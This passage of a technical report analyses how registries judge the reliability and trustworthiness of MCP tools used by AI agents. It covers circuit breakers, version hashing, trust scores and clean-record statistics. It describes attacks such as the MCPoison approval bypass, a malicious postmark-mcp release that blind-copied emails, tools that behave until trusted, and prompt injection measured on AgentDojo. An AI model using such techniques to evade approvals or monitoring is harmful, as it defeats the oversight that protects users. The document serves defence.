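Normal or low resource use doesn't show that a tool is safe. Deleting a folder takes less time than exporting it, and sending an extra copy of a small file may add only milliseconds. A tool that skips its own checks runs faster. The faulty log and metrics readers in Abuzakuk and colleagues' experiment returned empty text, which adds almost nothing to resource use. A call that sends data to an unfamiliar destination deserves attention even if its running time and resource use look normal.

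### Measured reliability of MCP servers

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start 400 servers chosen at random from the 7,258 in the official registry that run on the user's own machine. He tried each one once, without credentials or repairs. Of these, 48.8 percent completed the protocol's opening exchange, 37.5 percent failed to start, and 13.3 percent needed credentials. Of 24 servers that he had picked by hand, 66.7 percent worked, so studies of well-known servers probably overstate availability. The random sample may understate it somewhat, because Afsar did not retry temporary failures.

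Servers on the internet can also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 41.6 percent of the 464 servers confirmed in one July 2026 scan were missing three days later. A registry that checks servers only when adding them would soon list many that no longer respond.

In Microsoft's survey, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 tool results without an error flag, or 59 percent, described errors. The share in ordinary use may be much lower, because many of the servers required authorization that the researchers didn't have and a model wrote the test calls. But even if only 3 percent of invoice-export's apparent successes were unflagged errors, its true success rate would be about 95 percent, not 98.

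In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected failure reports from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and built a program that injects similar faults between agents and tools. Explicit errors made up 71.2 percent of the reported failures, wrong or malformed content 19.1 percent, and delays or missing answers 9.7 percent. These are shares of failures reported on GitHub and don't measure how often tools fail. They then gave 25 tasks to agents built with two open models and three software frameworks. Injecting faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but agents still completed 95.6 percent of their runs with the smaller model and 91.1 percent with the larger one. Tracking only completion would therefore have missed most of the drop in scores.

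### Choosing tools by their past performance

An agent can use health estimates to choose between tools that do the same job. *NetMCP* (Li, Du and Huang, 2025) tests an algorithm that combines how well a tool's description fits the request with the recent latency of its server. The latency score decreases if delays are high on average, growing or erratic, or if the server recently had very slow responses. In one simulation, five servers offered web search under different network conditions. A method that used only descriptions kept choosing a server that was down, and its failure rate was between 91 and 96 percent. The new algorithm had no failures.

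The size of this improvement depends on the setup. Li and colleagues counted any response slower than 1,000 milliseconds as a failure, the same threshold at which the algorithm treats a server as offline. The algorithm rated server health only by speed and availability. All five servers ran the same search code, so the experiment could not test whether the algorithm finds the tool with the most accurate results.

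Uncertainty and stability also matter in such choices. *Risk-Aware and Stable Edge Server Selection Under Network Latency SLOs* (2026) compares methods for a similar problem, choosing which nearby computer should process a request. Accounting for uncertainty in the delay, rather than using only the mean, reduced missed deadlines from 39 to 34 percent. Switching only when another computer had a clear advantage reduced the switching rate from 89.5 to 5.5 percent without increasing missed deadlines. Without such a rule, the choice between two invoice tools with almost equal estimates would keep changing as new results arrived.

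Choosing only the tool with the best record also produces little new data about the others. Thompson sampling, which *FlexiFlow* uses, reduces this problem by drawing a random value from each option's Beta distribution and picking the highest. An option with few calls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws the highest value and gets another trial.

When a language model chooses the tool itself, its notes on recent calls can distort the choice. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had 11 models choose between two tools with logs of 180 to 365 runs each. The better tool had succeeded in at least 80 percent of its runs and the worse one in at most 70 percent. In some scenarios the better tool had just failed by chance, and the model had written a lesson from that failure. A new session of the same model, which could see both the log and the lesson, chose the worse tool 11.6 percent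 of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the note was irrelevant. The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the failure signaled a current fault, so some of these choices were not clear mistakes. But the lesson contained no evidence beyond the log, which is a reason to compute health in ordinary code and keep the model's notes out of the estimate.

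### Circuit breakers

During an outage, an agent that waits for a tool's average success rate to fall wastes calls. A circuit breaker stops an application from calling a service that keeps failing. Michael Nygard popularized the pattern in his book *Release It*, according to Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker*. Microsoft's guidance for cloud applications describes three states. A closed breaker lets calls through and counts recent failures. If failures exceed a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens and returns an error at once without calling the service. After a delay, it becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through, then closes if they succeed or opens again if they fail.

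SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker*, the documentation of a Java library, describes a breaker that by default checks the last 20 calls, opens if half of them failed, waits 5 seconds and then closes after one successful test call. With these settings, a breaker on invoice-export would open after about ten of the 20 failures. The single test is a weak check, since a tool that fails half its calls would pass it half the time.

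Test calls and retries can do damage. After a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the tool acted. A retry may duplicate the action, but without one the task may remain unfinished (Liu, Liu and Lu, *RetryBench*, 2026). A service can prevent duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it recognize a repeated request. In the *RetryBench* tests, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a second, unneeded key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Ordinary code, rather than the model, should therefore handle the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking the state of the outside system before any retry. For invoice-export, the software would look for the September file in the archive. A payment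 tool needs a harmless test call, such as a balance query, though a successful query doesn't show that payments work.

Waiting often won't fix the fault. In the GitHub issues that Iannillo and colleagues used for their fault mix, 91.3 percent of failures were permanent, meaning they recurred until someone intervened. GitHub issues overrepresent such failures because people rarely report a problem that disappears by itself. Still, a breaker that keeps reopening should alert a person. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends letting administrators open or close the circuit by hand and having the application log calls that fail while it is open. The registry should count those calls separately, because they never reached the tool and so provide no evidence about its health.

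*PruneTIR* (2026) describes a similar mechanism for a model's own errors. If the model repeatedly fails to correct a faulty tool call, the system temporarily makes it reason without tools. The model may have caused this suspension by passing bad arguments, so a registry should not automatically count it against the tool.

A circuit breaker reacts only to failures that the software can detect. If invoice-export leaves out eleven invoices but returns a valid file each time, the breaker stays closed.

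## Version profiles: which tool a history belongs to

A version profile identifies the code, description and configuration that a tool's execution history belongs to. The supplier has delivered version 1.5 of invoice-export, but all 1,000 calls in the company's registry were to version 1.4. The supplier's notes list an updated date library and a new option for foreign currencies. Whether 1.5 counts as the same tool and keeps the existing record, or starts with none, depends on the version profile.

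### What identifies a tool

A registry could identify a tool by its name, its publisher, its version number, a hash of its description, a hash of its code, or the full configuration in which it runs. When the tool changes, whether it still counts as the same tool depends on which of these the registry uses.

If the supplier rewrites the tool's description but leaves the code alone, the old success rate still applies to the requests the tool used to get. But the model reads the description to decide when and how to call the tool, so if the new text mentions draft invoices, the model will start sending requests the tool has never handled.

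The supplier might instead update only a library. A new date library could cause the time-zone error that drops eleven invoices from the evening of 30 September, even though invoice-export's own code has not changed.

If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the supplier can change it without notice while the company still sees the same name, version number and description. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, note that an ordinary MCP call contains only the tool's name and arguments, so the call doesn't identify the program that will handle it.

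Another firm might also buy the supplier. The code is the same on the day of the sale, so the 1,000 exports predict the next export as well as before. They are a worse guide to the next update, because different people will write it.

The table shows which keys would change in each case, assuming the supplier keeps the description in a separate file from the code.

| Key | New description | New library | Remote service altered silently | New owner |
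|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | No | No | No | No |
| Publisher | No | No | No | Only if the account changes |
| Version number | If the publisher raises it | If the publisher raises it | No | No |
| Hash of description | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hash of code | No | Only if it covers libraries | No | No |
| Full configuration | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it includes the publisher |

Tracking the full configuration detects the most changes, but a single hash of it wouldn't show which part had changed. A registry should store the parts separately because they matter for different predictions. The code, libraries and settings affect how reliably the tool will run, the description affects which requests it will get, and the publisher affects what future updates may contain.

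The configuration can include the connected session as well as files. Kim and Kang had a model form a call to list the tasks in the current session of OpenClaw, an agent program. That session was empty. In all three trials, when the software reconnected to a different session before running the call, the call returned a task from the new session, even though the tool's description and the arguments had not changed.

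### Hashes, manifests and pinned versions

When the company approves version 1.4, it can store a content hash of the files and check before each run that the installed files still produce the same hash. A manifest lists such hashes for the tool's code, description, libraries and settings. If the supplier signs the manifest with a private key, the company can confirm that it came from the supplier and nobody altered it on the way. Version pinning makes the host run only the approved version. A renewed-approval rule requires a person to review any change before the host accepts it.

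With these methods the company knows which files it is running, but a correctly signed file can still do harm. In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale describes this as the gap between artifact integrity and behavioral integrity. In one of Kale's examples, a tool passes verification at publication, but weeks later its operator changes the server and the tool begins to send request data elsewhere. The signature remains valid because the signed file has not changed. A server can also turn harmful after a set number of calls without any update, an attack that *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) simulates.

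Kale proposes a proxy between the agent and the server. It would confirm that the tool being called is the one the agent accepted earlier, compare the server's outgoing connections with a declared list, and check each response against its schema. The connection check would not work for a remote tool, because the company doesn't control the network around it.

Pinning an old release because of its long record also keeps its flaws in place. Kim and Kang sent the same call to two releases of a reference MCP server for Git, the version-control program. The older release treated an argument as a command option and created a file it should not have, while the newer release rejected the call. The older of two releases of DBHub, a database server, changed data in read-only mode, and the newer one refused to. The relevant description was the same in both Git releases, so a hash of it would not have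 distinguished them.

### Approval by name: MCPoison

In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, a project can contain a file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and arguments. Cursor asked the developer to approve an entry the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this approval only to the entry's name, a vulnerability they called MCPoison.

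Three researchers at the security company Check Point demonstrated an attack in a shared code repository. They added an entry with a harmless command and waited for the victim to approve it. They then replaced the command with one that gave them remote control of the victim's computer. Cursor ran the new command without prompting for approval, and ran it again each time the victim opened the project.

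The attacker needs write access to the repository or the victim's files, according to MITRE's official record of the vulnerability, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). The record gives a severity of 7.2 out of 10, and an assessment dated 4 August 2025 lists no exploitation.

Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. In Charikov and colleagues' tests, any change to an entry now triggers a new approval request, even an added space. This is much safer than matching names, but it also interrupts people over changes that have no effect, and they may stop reading the requests if they see too many. An editor could avoid some of these requests by parsing the file before hashing the command and arguments, so that spacing between fields doesn't matter.

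The text of an entry is also an incomplete key. If an approved entry starts a script, someone can change the script without changing the entry, so the profile needs a hash of the script as well.

### Fifteen clean versions: postmark-mcp

Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes an MCP server that lets agents send email. The security company Koi reported that a developer had copied the server's code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. By Koi's account, fifteen versions worked as expected before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address.

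The package's clean versions covered about two days, a much shorter history than Koi's article suggests. The article gives the impression that people had relied on the tool for a long time, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. Snyk, another security company, also dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September, and found version 1.0.18 on npm two days later. Fifteen clean releases in about two days are weak evidence of anything. A registry should count calls and days of use, because a publisher can produce version numbers at will.

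The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth of them were in active use, which would mean about 300 organizations. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads.

A registry that identified tools by name could have credited the copy with the official server's history from the day the copy appeared. Postmark says it had never published its server on npm before the incident, so checking the publisher would have exposed the copy. The publisher key was no further help to anyone who had already accepted the developer, because the same person released the clean versions and the harmful one.

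A hash of the code would have changed with version 1.0.16, but also with each version before it. Someone who had already approved fifteen updates in two days could easily have approved the next. An approval request that displayed the changed lines would have given that person a better chance of catching the problem, because the only new line added an outside address to every email. The execution history would not have helped, because the emails still reached their recipients and a registry would have recorded each one as a success.

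### When the definition and the computation diverge

A tool's code can also change while the description the model reads stays the same. *REGAL* (Agrawal, 2026) uses the term "tool drift" for a growing mismatch between the definition the model sees and the computation the system performs. The paper concerns agents that answer questions about a company's engineering data, such as why an app's crash rate rose. If an engineer changes how the company calculates the crash rate but forgets to update the description, the model will misinterpret a number that looks normal. An auditor may have trouble finding the error later because the call succeeded.

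Agrawal's remedy is a single registry entry for each metric, containing its description, the function that retrieves it, and its access and caching rules. Software generates the tool from this entry, so engineers no longer maintain the definition and the implementation separately. An engineer could still write a description that doesn't match the function. The method also requires control of the tool's code, which the company has for its own tools but not for invoice-export.

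The design versions its metric definitions and keeps the raw data, so engineers can recalculate old values under a new definition. Similarly, a company that changes its definition of a successful call can rescore the old calls whose results it kept.

Agrawal built a prototype and tried it with a few engineers and scenarios, without running a competing system under the same conditions. The case study shows that the design is workable, but Agrawal did not measure how much drift it prevents.

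### Checking calls against an approved contract

Gupta (2026), in *ToolContractGate*, describes a program that compares each proposed call with a contract for the tool. The contract lists the versions, inputs and effects that an operator has approved. It also stores a hash of the tool's OpenAPI file, a standard description of a web service's interface. The program runs ten checks in this order:

1. A contract exists for the identifier in the request.
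2. The contract allows the requested version.
3. The tool's name matches the contract.
4. The caller has the required permissions.
5. The arguments fit the input schema.
6. The OpenAPI file matched its stored hash when the program started.
7. The declared side effects are no stronger than the contract allows.
8. The request does not waive a confirmation that the contract requires.
9. The arguments are within the size limit.
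10. The declared audit class is no lower than the contract's.

By default, failing any of the first eight checks produces BLOCK. Oversized arguments produce WARN, which lets the call through with a warning. A low audit class produces REVIEW, which holds the call for a person. If several checks fail, the most severe ruling applies, in the order BLOCK, REVIEW, WARN, ALLOW.

Gupta tested the program on 45 constructed cases. It flagged all 35 unsafe ones, with 29 blocks, 3 reviews and 3 warnings, and allowed all 10 safe ones. The schema check alone caught 8. Most of the unsafe cases directly break one of the listed rules, so the perfect score shows that the checks work as written. It does not predict how many harmful calls the program would catch, or how many good ones it would block, in real use.

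The hash comparison, the check most relevant to tool identity, did not affect this result because none of the cases contained a mismatched file. Gupta examined it separately, and editing the OpenAPI file while the program was running did not change its rulings until a restart. The hash also covers only the interface description, not the running service. If a tool declared as read-only begins to write records, its calls still pass. The program skips the side-effect check when a request declares no side effects. It also only returns rulings, so the host must enforce them.

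With this program in place, a call to invoice-export 1.5 would fail the second check until someone added 1.5 to the contract. The contract has no field for past calls, so the 1,000 exports under version 1.4 would not affect the result.

### Calls that wait while the tool changes

A tool's version can also change between a person's approval and the call itself. When a call to GitHub's MCP server creates a code repository without specifying its visibility, version 1.4 makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. Suppose the model reads the 1.4 definition and leaves the setting out, and a person approves the call. If an operator returns to version 1.3 while the call is waiting, the approved call will create a public repository. Kim and Kang call this schema-epoch drift and reproduced it with the real server software and a recorder in place of GitHub.

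They also tested the timing with an invented tool and the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The tool's default recipient changed while calls were waiting for permission. All 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient.

The proposed solution, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each pending call to the program and configuration behind the tool definition the model read. The call runs on that program as long as the program is available. When the model forms the call, the host may also record one approved successor, which can take over only after the original has fully retired. Later decisions can remove a program from this record but can't add one, so using a newer version requires a new call and any approval required by the operator's policy.

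To approve a successor automatically, the system estimates what the new program would do with these particular arguments. Reviewers first write a profile that maps one part of the program's source code to its possible effects. For call i and program e, the condition is

actual effects(e, i) ⊆ S(e, i) ⊆ C(i)

where S is the set of effects predicted from the profile and C is the set the call's approval permits. The software checks that S lies within C. The reviewers are responsible for the other half, that the profile leaves out no effect within its stated scope. If the code no longer has the structure they reviewed, the system declines to approve the successor.

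Kim and Kang compared this method with simpler rules on six calls approved under version 1.4 of GitHub's server. Three specified a private repository, and three left the setting out. The researchers then retired version 1.4, leaving version 1.3.

| Rule | Calls that specified "private" | Calls that left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the exact version | 0 of 3 completed | 0 of 3 completed |
| Reject the other version for all calls | 0 of 3 completed | 0 of 3 completed |
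| Accept the other version for all calls | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed, all public |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 completed | 0 of 3 completed |

Only the last rule completed the safe calls and stopped the others. ETDI, an earlier proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, stores a hash of the approved definition and requires new approval when the definition changes. That protects against a rewritten definition but would miss the Git case, where the program's behavior changed but the relevant definition did not.

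The approach takes considerable preparation. Kim and Kang wrote profiles for four servers and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles worked unchanged on 29, and the system escalated the other three because DBHub's developers had reorganized their code. The researchers chose releases around known changes in behavior, so these results don't measure how often a profile would still work after an ordinary update. In a deployment across three virtual machines, the checks added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call when calls ran one at a time. With 32 calls running at once, throughput was 62.7 percent of the unprotected level.

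The guarantee also depends on a trusted host, gateway and registry, and on every call passing through them. Automatic approval requires the program's source code. Without the supplier's code for invoice-export, the company could run a pending call on the exact version, have a reviewer approve a successor by hand, or ask for a new call.

In the GitHub comparison, version 1.3 was an acceptable replacement for calls that specified "private" but a dangerous one for calls that didn't, so a registry can carry over only part of a tool's history to a new version. If the company could establish that the new currency option in invoice-export 1.5 doesn't affect ordinary exports, it could carry over the record for those and start a new one for foreign currencies.

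### How much history a new version inherits

When the company can't separate the calls this way, its registry needs a general rule for how much history to carry over. Full carry-over gives version 1.5 all 980 successes and 20 failures, and a reset gives it none of them. Discounted carry-over multiplies both counts by a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.05, 980 successes become 49 and 20 failures become 1, so the 1,000 old calls count as much as 50 new ones.

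The next table shows the Beta estimate for each rule, in percent, calculated the same way as for tool health. The last two columns show the estimate after version 1.5 has handled 20 exports of its own.

| Rule | Counts at the start | Estimate | 5 percent lower bound | After 10 failures in 20 | After 20 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full carry-over | 980 and 20 | 97.9 | 97 | 97.0 | 97.9 |
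| Discounted, weight 0.05 | 49 and 1 | 96.2 | 91 | 83.3 | 97.2 |
| Reset | 0 and 0 | 50.0 | 5 | 50.0 | 95.5 |

Under full carry-over, a version that fails half its exports still has an estimated success rate of 97 percent after 20 calls. A reset responds fastest, but it gives 1.5 the same starting estimate as a tool from an unknown supplier. Discounting keeps the old success rate as a first guess and lets new results change it quickly. The weight of 0.05 is only an example. The company could base the weight on how much success rates changed after earlier updates, and could use a higher one for a small correction than for a rewrite.

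This suits tool health for practical reasons. Most updates leave much of the code alone, so the old rate is a sensible starting point. If 1.5 is less reliable, many of its failures will appear in the record within a few dozen calls and lower the estimate. Until then, some exports will fail and an employee will have to repeat them.

Safety is different because the carried-over counts show how many files were valid, not whether the tool did harm, and new calls would not correct this. If a registry had applied this rule to postmark-mcp, version 1.0.16 would have started with a high score, and each stolen email would have raised that score.

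Even if the counts measured harm, an old rate of harmless calls could provide little evidence about a deliberate change. One added line raised the share of emails copied from zero to 100%. An attacker can wait until a tool has a good reputation before releasing a harmful version, whereas ordinary bugs don't depend on reputation. Giving the old counts less weight doesn't solve this, because it reduces the amount of old evidence without changing the ratio of successes to failures.

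A registry can therefore use different rules for estimating health and granting permissions. The company can start the health estimate for version 1.5 at 49 and 1, while its permission policy treats 1.5 as a new tool and requires an employee to approve each export. To relax that requirement, the company would need evidence about the update itself, such as a review of the changed lines or a sandbox record of where version 1.5 sends data.

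Resetting the record after every change would waste people's attention and encourage them to put off security fixes. Separate hashes help avoid this. If the supplier releases version 1.6 that only clarifies the description, and the hashes of the code, libraries and settings match those of 1.5, the company can carry over the whole record for the same kinds of request. Someone still has to read the new description, because the model will act on it.

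## What a good record shows about safety

The company could delay the update to version 1.5 and consider letting version 1.4 of invoice-export, which has 1,000 recorded calls, run without an employee's approval. The health estimate of 97.9 percent isn't enough to decide this, because trusting a tool means judging how much harm it would do if people and software checked it less.

### Healthy tools that do harm, and unhealthy ones that don't

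The malicious version of postmark-mcp reliably delivered emails but also copied each one to its developer, so its health was good even though it was harmful. Suppose the company also has a tool that draws charts and fails a third of the time. It runs in a sandbox without a network connection, can't change stored files, and returns each chart to an employee who notices immediately if it's missing. The tool's health is poor, but the company can let it run without approval because a failure wastes only a few seconds.

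A tool's success rate matters to trust when a failure directly causes harm, as with a payment tool that sometimes pays a bill twice. Otherwise, trust depends more on what the tool can access and what it does with that access.

Some published scores combine health and trust. Missy's *Trust Scoring*, a documentation page for software that runs agents, describes a score from 0 to 1,000 for each tool, MCP server and model provider. Each starts at 500. By default, a success adds 10 points, a failure such as a timeout subtracts 50, and a policy violation subtracts 200. The chart tool would lose an average of 10 points per call and fall to 200, the default threshold for extra checks, after about 30 calls. A tool that succeeded 98 percent of the time and secretly copied every file would gain an average of 8.8 points per call and reach the maximum after about 60 calls, unless something detected the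 copying.

Microsoft documents a score for whole agents in which policy compliance and security each count for 25 percent. Output quality, resource efficiency and collaboration make up the other half. If the total is a weighted average, an agent with the worst security rating could still get three quarters of the maximum score.

### The argument from a clean record

Suppose none of the company's 1,000 records shows a harmful effect. An argument from this record to trust in invoice-export needs four premises:

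1. The past calls did no harm.
2. If a call had done harm, the company would have noticed.
3. Future calls will resemble the past ones.
4. The tool does not choose its behavior according to whether anyone trusts it.

The company can only infer from the lack of recorded harm that past calls were harmless, so this conclusion is no more reliable than its monitoring. Even if all four premises hold, 1,000 calls only put an upper bound on the rate of harm.

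To find the limit, suppose each call does harm with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n calls all do no harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 calls, the limit is 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5 percent of the time, and in that sense the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for procedures that have had no complications, as long as there were more than 30 patients. *Confidence Intervals for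 Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, −ln(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. At 99 percent confidence, the limit for 1,000 calls is 0.46 percent.

At a rate of 0.3 percent, the next 1,000 exports would include three harmful ones on average. The company could accept that if harm means a file in the wrong folder, but not if it means publishing the customer list. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless calls, or 300 years at 1,000 exports a year.

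*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to tests in which AI models produced no harmful output. It measures how strongly a clean result favors one harm rate over another. The table applies this measure to 1,000 harmless calls and compares each harm rate with half that rate.

| Harm rates compared | Chance of a clean record at the higher rate | Support for the lower rate |
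|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.004% | 154 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 37% | 1.65 to 1 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 90% | 1.05 to 1 |

The record is strong evidence that the tool does not cause harm often, but it provides almost no evidence about rare harm, which may worry the company most.

These figures also assume the calls are independent. If employees run exports in month-end batches, the calls in a batch share the same data and settings and tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of calls by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation within a batch. With batches of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 calls count as about 294 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1 percent. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation.

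The limit also applies to only one tool at a time. If the company wants to be 95 percent confident about 50 tools at once, the simplest correction is to allow only a 0.1 percent chance that each tool's limit is wrong. This raises the limit for a tool with 1,000 harmless calls from 0.3 to about 0.7 percent.

### Harm that nobody notices

Medical researchers have the same problem with trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The company has a decent number of calls, but its success figure comes from checking that the files were valid, not from looking for harm.

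Poor detection weakens the limit. If monitoring catches a share s of harmful calls, a clean record of n calls limits only the rate of detected harm, s × p, so the limit on the harm rate p is 3/(n × s). With 1,000 calls and monitoring that catches a tenth of harmful ones, the limit is 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. If monitoring can't catch the harm at all, a clean record gives no limit, however many calls it covers.

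In the postmark-mcp case, email recipients could not see the blind copy. Koi's risk-detection software flagged changes in the package's behavior, according to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*.

An operator can best answer this objection by measuring how well its monitoring works. Kaur recommends a positive control, which for AI models means running the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The company could build a copy of invoice-export that sends an extra file to another server, run it 20 times with made-up invoices, and count how often the monitoring catches it. A sandbox that holds every connection to an unlisted host should catch all 20. Some harm also comes to light without monitoring, since a supplier whose invoice goes unpaid will complain. But neither method detects copying that happens on the supplier's own server after a legitimate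 request.

### Future calls that differ from past ones

A clean record covers only the kinds of calls it contains. Suppose invoice-export sends files larger than 50 megabytes through an outside transfer service. If none of the 1,000 exports was that large, the transfer service won't appear in the record, but a growing company will eventually produce such a file. More generally, Kaur points out that harm may be confined to inputs that were rare in the test and are common in later use. Without some assumption linking the test to later use, harmless tests therefore place no limit on the rate of harm in later use.

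Removing the approval step also changes which calls get through, because the tool may now run odd requests that employees used to reject, such as one for every invoice since the company's founding.

A defender of the record can reply that it comes from real work. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. An execution history doesn't start with that gap. The company can also limit the reduced checking to calls like those on record, with the same version, the same destination and a similar file size, and require approval for all others. Software can then enforce much of the third premise, but only for the features the company thought to record.

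### Tools that wait until someone trusts them

The rule of three treats harm as random, with a fixed rate. A tool written to behave for 1,000 calls and steal the file on the next one has no such rate. It is certain to produce the clean record, and so is a harmless tool, so the record doesn't help tell them apart. Collecting more calls doesn't help if the attacker can pick a larger number. Researchers have built and tested such staged attacks, and a supplier could attempt something similar by treating customers differently once they stop checking.

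A long clean record is still some evidence of safety, because an attacker who waits has to provide a working service and risk discovery the whole time. Suppose the company first puts the chance that invoice-export is malicious at 1 percent, and believes that half of all malicious tools would have struck and been caught within 1,000 calls. After 1,000 clean calls, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. Another 1,000 clean calls won't lower it further if the remaining attackers are waiting for the approvals to stop.

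A company can guard better against delayed attacks when a tool runs on its own machine. A delayed attack needs a trigger, such as a call counter, a date or a message from outside. A reviewer can look for such triggers in a fixed version of the code, and a sandbox can block outside messages. The company can also keep checking a random sample of calls in a way the tool can't detect. All of this evidence comes from outside the execution record, and little of it is available for a remote tool, because the supplier can count the calls and change the code at any time.

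### How score rules treat violations

When a registry reduces a tool's history to a trust score, the update rule determines how much good behavior offsets a violation. In Missy, 20 successes offset one violation, so a tool that breaks policy once in every 21 calls keeps the same score on average. If violations are rarer, the score climbs to 1,000. Each violation then lowers it to 800, and 20 successes restore it. The documentation labels scores from 800 to 1,000 "Highly trusted", so an export tool that had reached 1,000 would keep that label indefinitely even if it broke policy on every 101st call, or about ten times in 1,000 exports. Missy also loses all scores, good and bad, whenever it restarts.

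The agentmesh library (agentmesh) scores agents with a similar additive rule. Each success adds a fixed reward, up to a ceiling of 1,000, but the score also decays with the time since its last update.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system, AgentCap, that scores agents, as Missy does, so a low score may reflect a manipulated model and not a bad tool. AgentCap calculates its scores by multiplying, while Missy adds and subtracts. AgentCap stands between the agent and its tools and issues a signed, short-lived permission for each approved call. It approves a call only if seven conditions hold, including that the agent's trust score meets a threshold and that sensitive arguments have a trustworthy origin. For example, the recipient of a payment can't come solely from a document the agent has read.

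The trust score t lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.8. After a normal outcome it becomes

t + r(1 − t)

and after an anomaly it becomes

t(1 − d)

With the default values, r = 0.01 and d = 0.3, a normal outcome raises the score by 1 percent of its distance from 1, while an anomaly lowers the score by 30 percent. Denied requests count as anomalies, and so do completed calls that the host labels anomalous. Three anomalies in a row take the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third.

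Suppose again that one call in 21 goes wrong, at random. The average score settles where the expected gain from 20 normal calls equals the expected loss from one anomaly:

20 × 0.01 × (1 − t) = 0.3 × t

This gives t = 0.4. If the anomaly occurs on exactly every 21st call, the score eventually varies between about 0.30 and 0.43. At the 11th anomaly, it would fall below 0.3, the level at which AgentCap revokes everything and sandboxes the agent. Under the same pattern, Missy's score would stay between 500 and 700 and never trigger anything. The table compares the scores after many calls at other anomaly rates.

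| Share of calls with a violation | Missy's score | AgentCap's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | Falls to 100 or below | 0.25 |
| 1 in 21 | Level | 0.40 |
| 1 in 101 | Rises to 800 or above | 0.77 |
| 1 in 1,001 | Rises to 800 or above | 0.97 |

Neither AgentCap's score nor Missy's is a probability of harm. AgentCap's distinguishes between different violation rates, whereas Missy's pushes nearly every tool toward the top or bottom of the scale. But AgentCap's averages depend on r and d, whose values Suresh and Gao chose without fitting them to data on real agents.

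AgentCap's evaluation tested how much its settings matter by changing one at a time across 23 configurations. The system sandboxed the misbehaving agent in all of them, after 1 to 10 anomalies, and each trial's one legitimate request still went through.

| Setting changed | Values tried | Anomalies before sandboxing |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate d | 0.1 to 0.7 | 10 down to 1 |
| Recovery rate r | 0.005 to 0.05 | 3 throughout |
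| Threshold for partial revocation | 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 throughout |
| Threshold for sandboxing | 0.2 to 0.4 | 4 down to 2 |
| Initial trust | 0.6 to 1.0 | 2 up to 4 |

The recovery rate r probably made no difference because the anomalies came one after another, leaving little or no chance to recover between them. With one random anomaly in 21 calls, r matters a great deal, since the average score is 0.25 when r is 0.005 and 0.77 when r is 0.05. The sweep therefore shows how quickly AgentCap contains an agent that keeps misbehaving, but not how it treats one that misbehaves occasionally.

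Suresh and Gao also ran AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's data tries to redirect it. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6 to 5.1 percent with GPT-4o and from 33.2 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. In runs without attacks, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. These results come from all seven conditions together, so they don't show what the trust score contributed.

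One violation can deserve more weight than either rule gives it. In Kaur's framework, 1,000 harmless calls favor a harm rate of 0.005 percent over 0.01 percent by only 1.05 to 1. If one of the 1,000 calls is harmful, the record favors the higher rate by 1.9 to 1. One confirmed theft is enough to establish that a tool deliberately steals data, and no number of later successes should restore its score.

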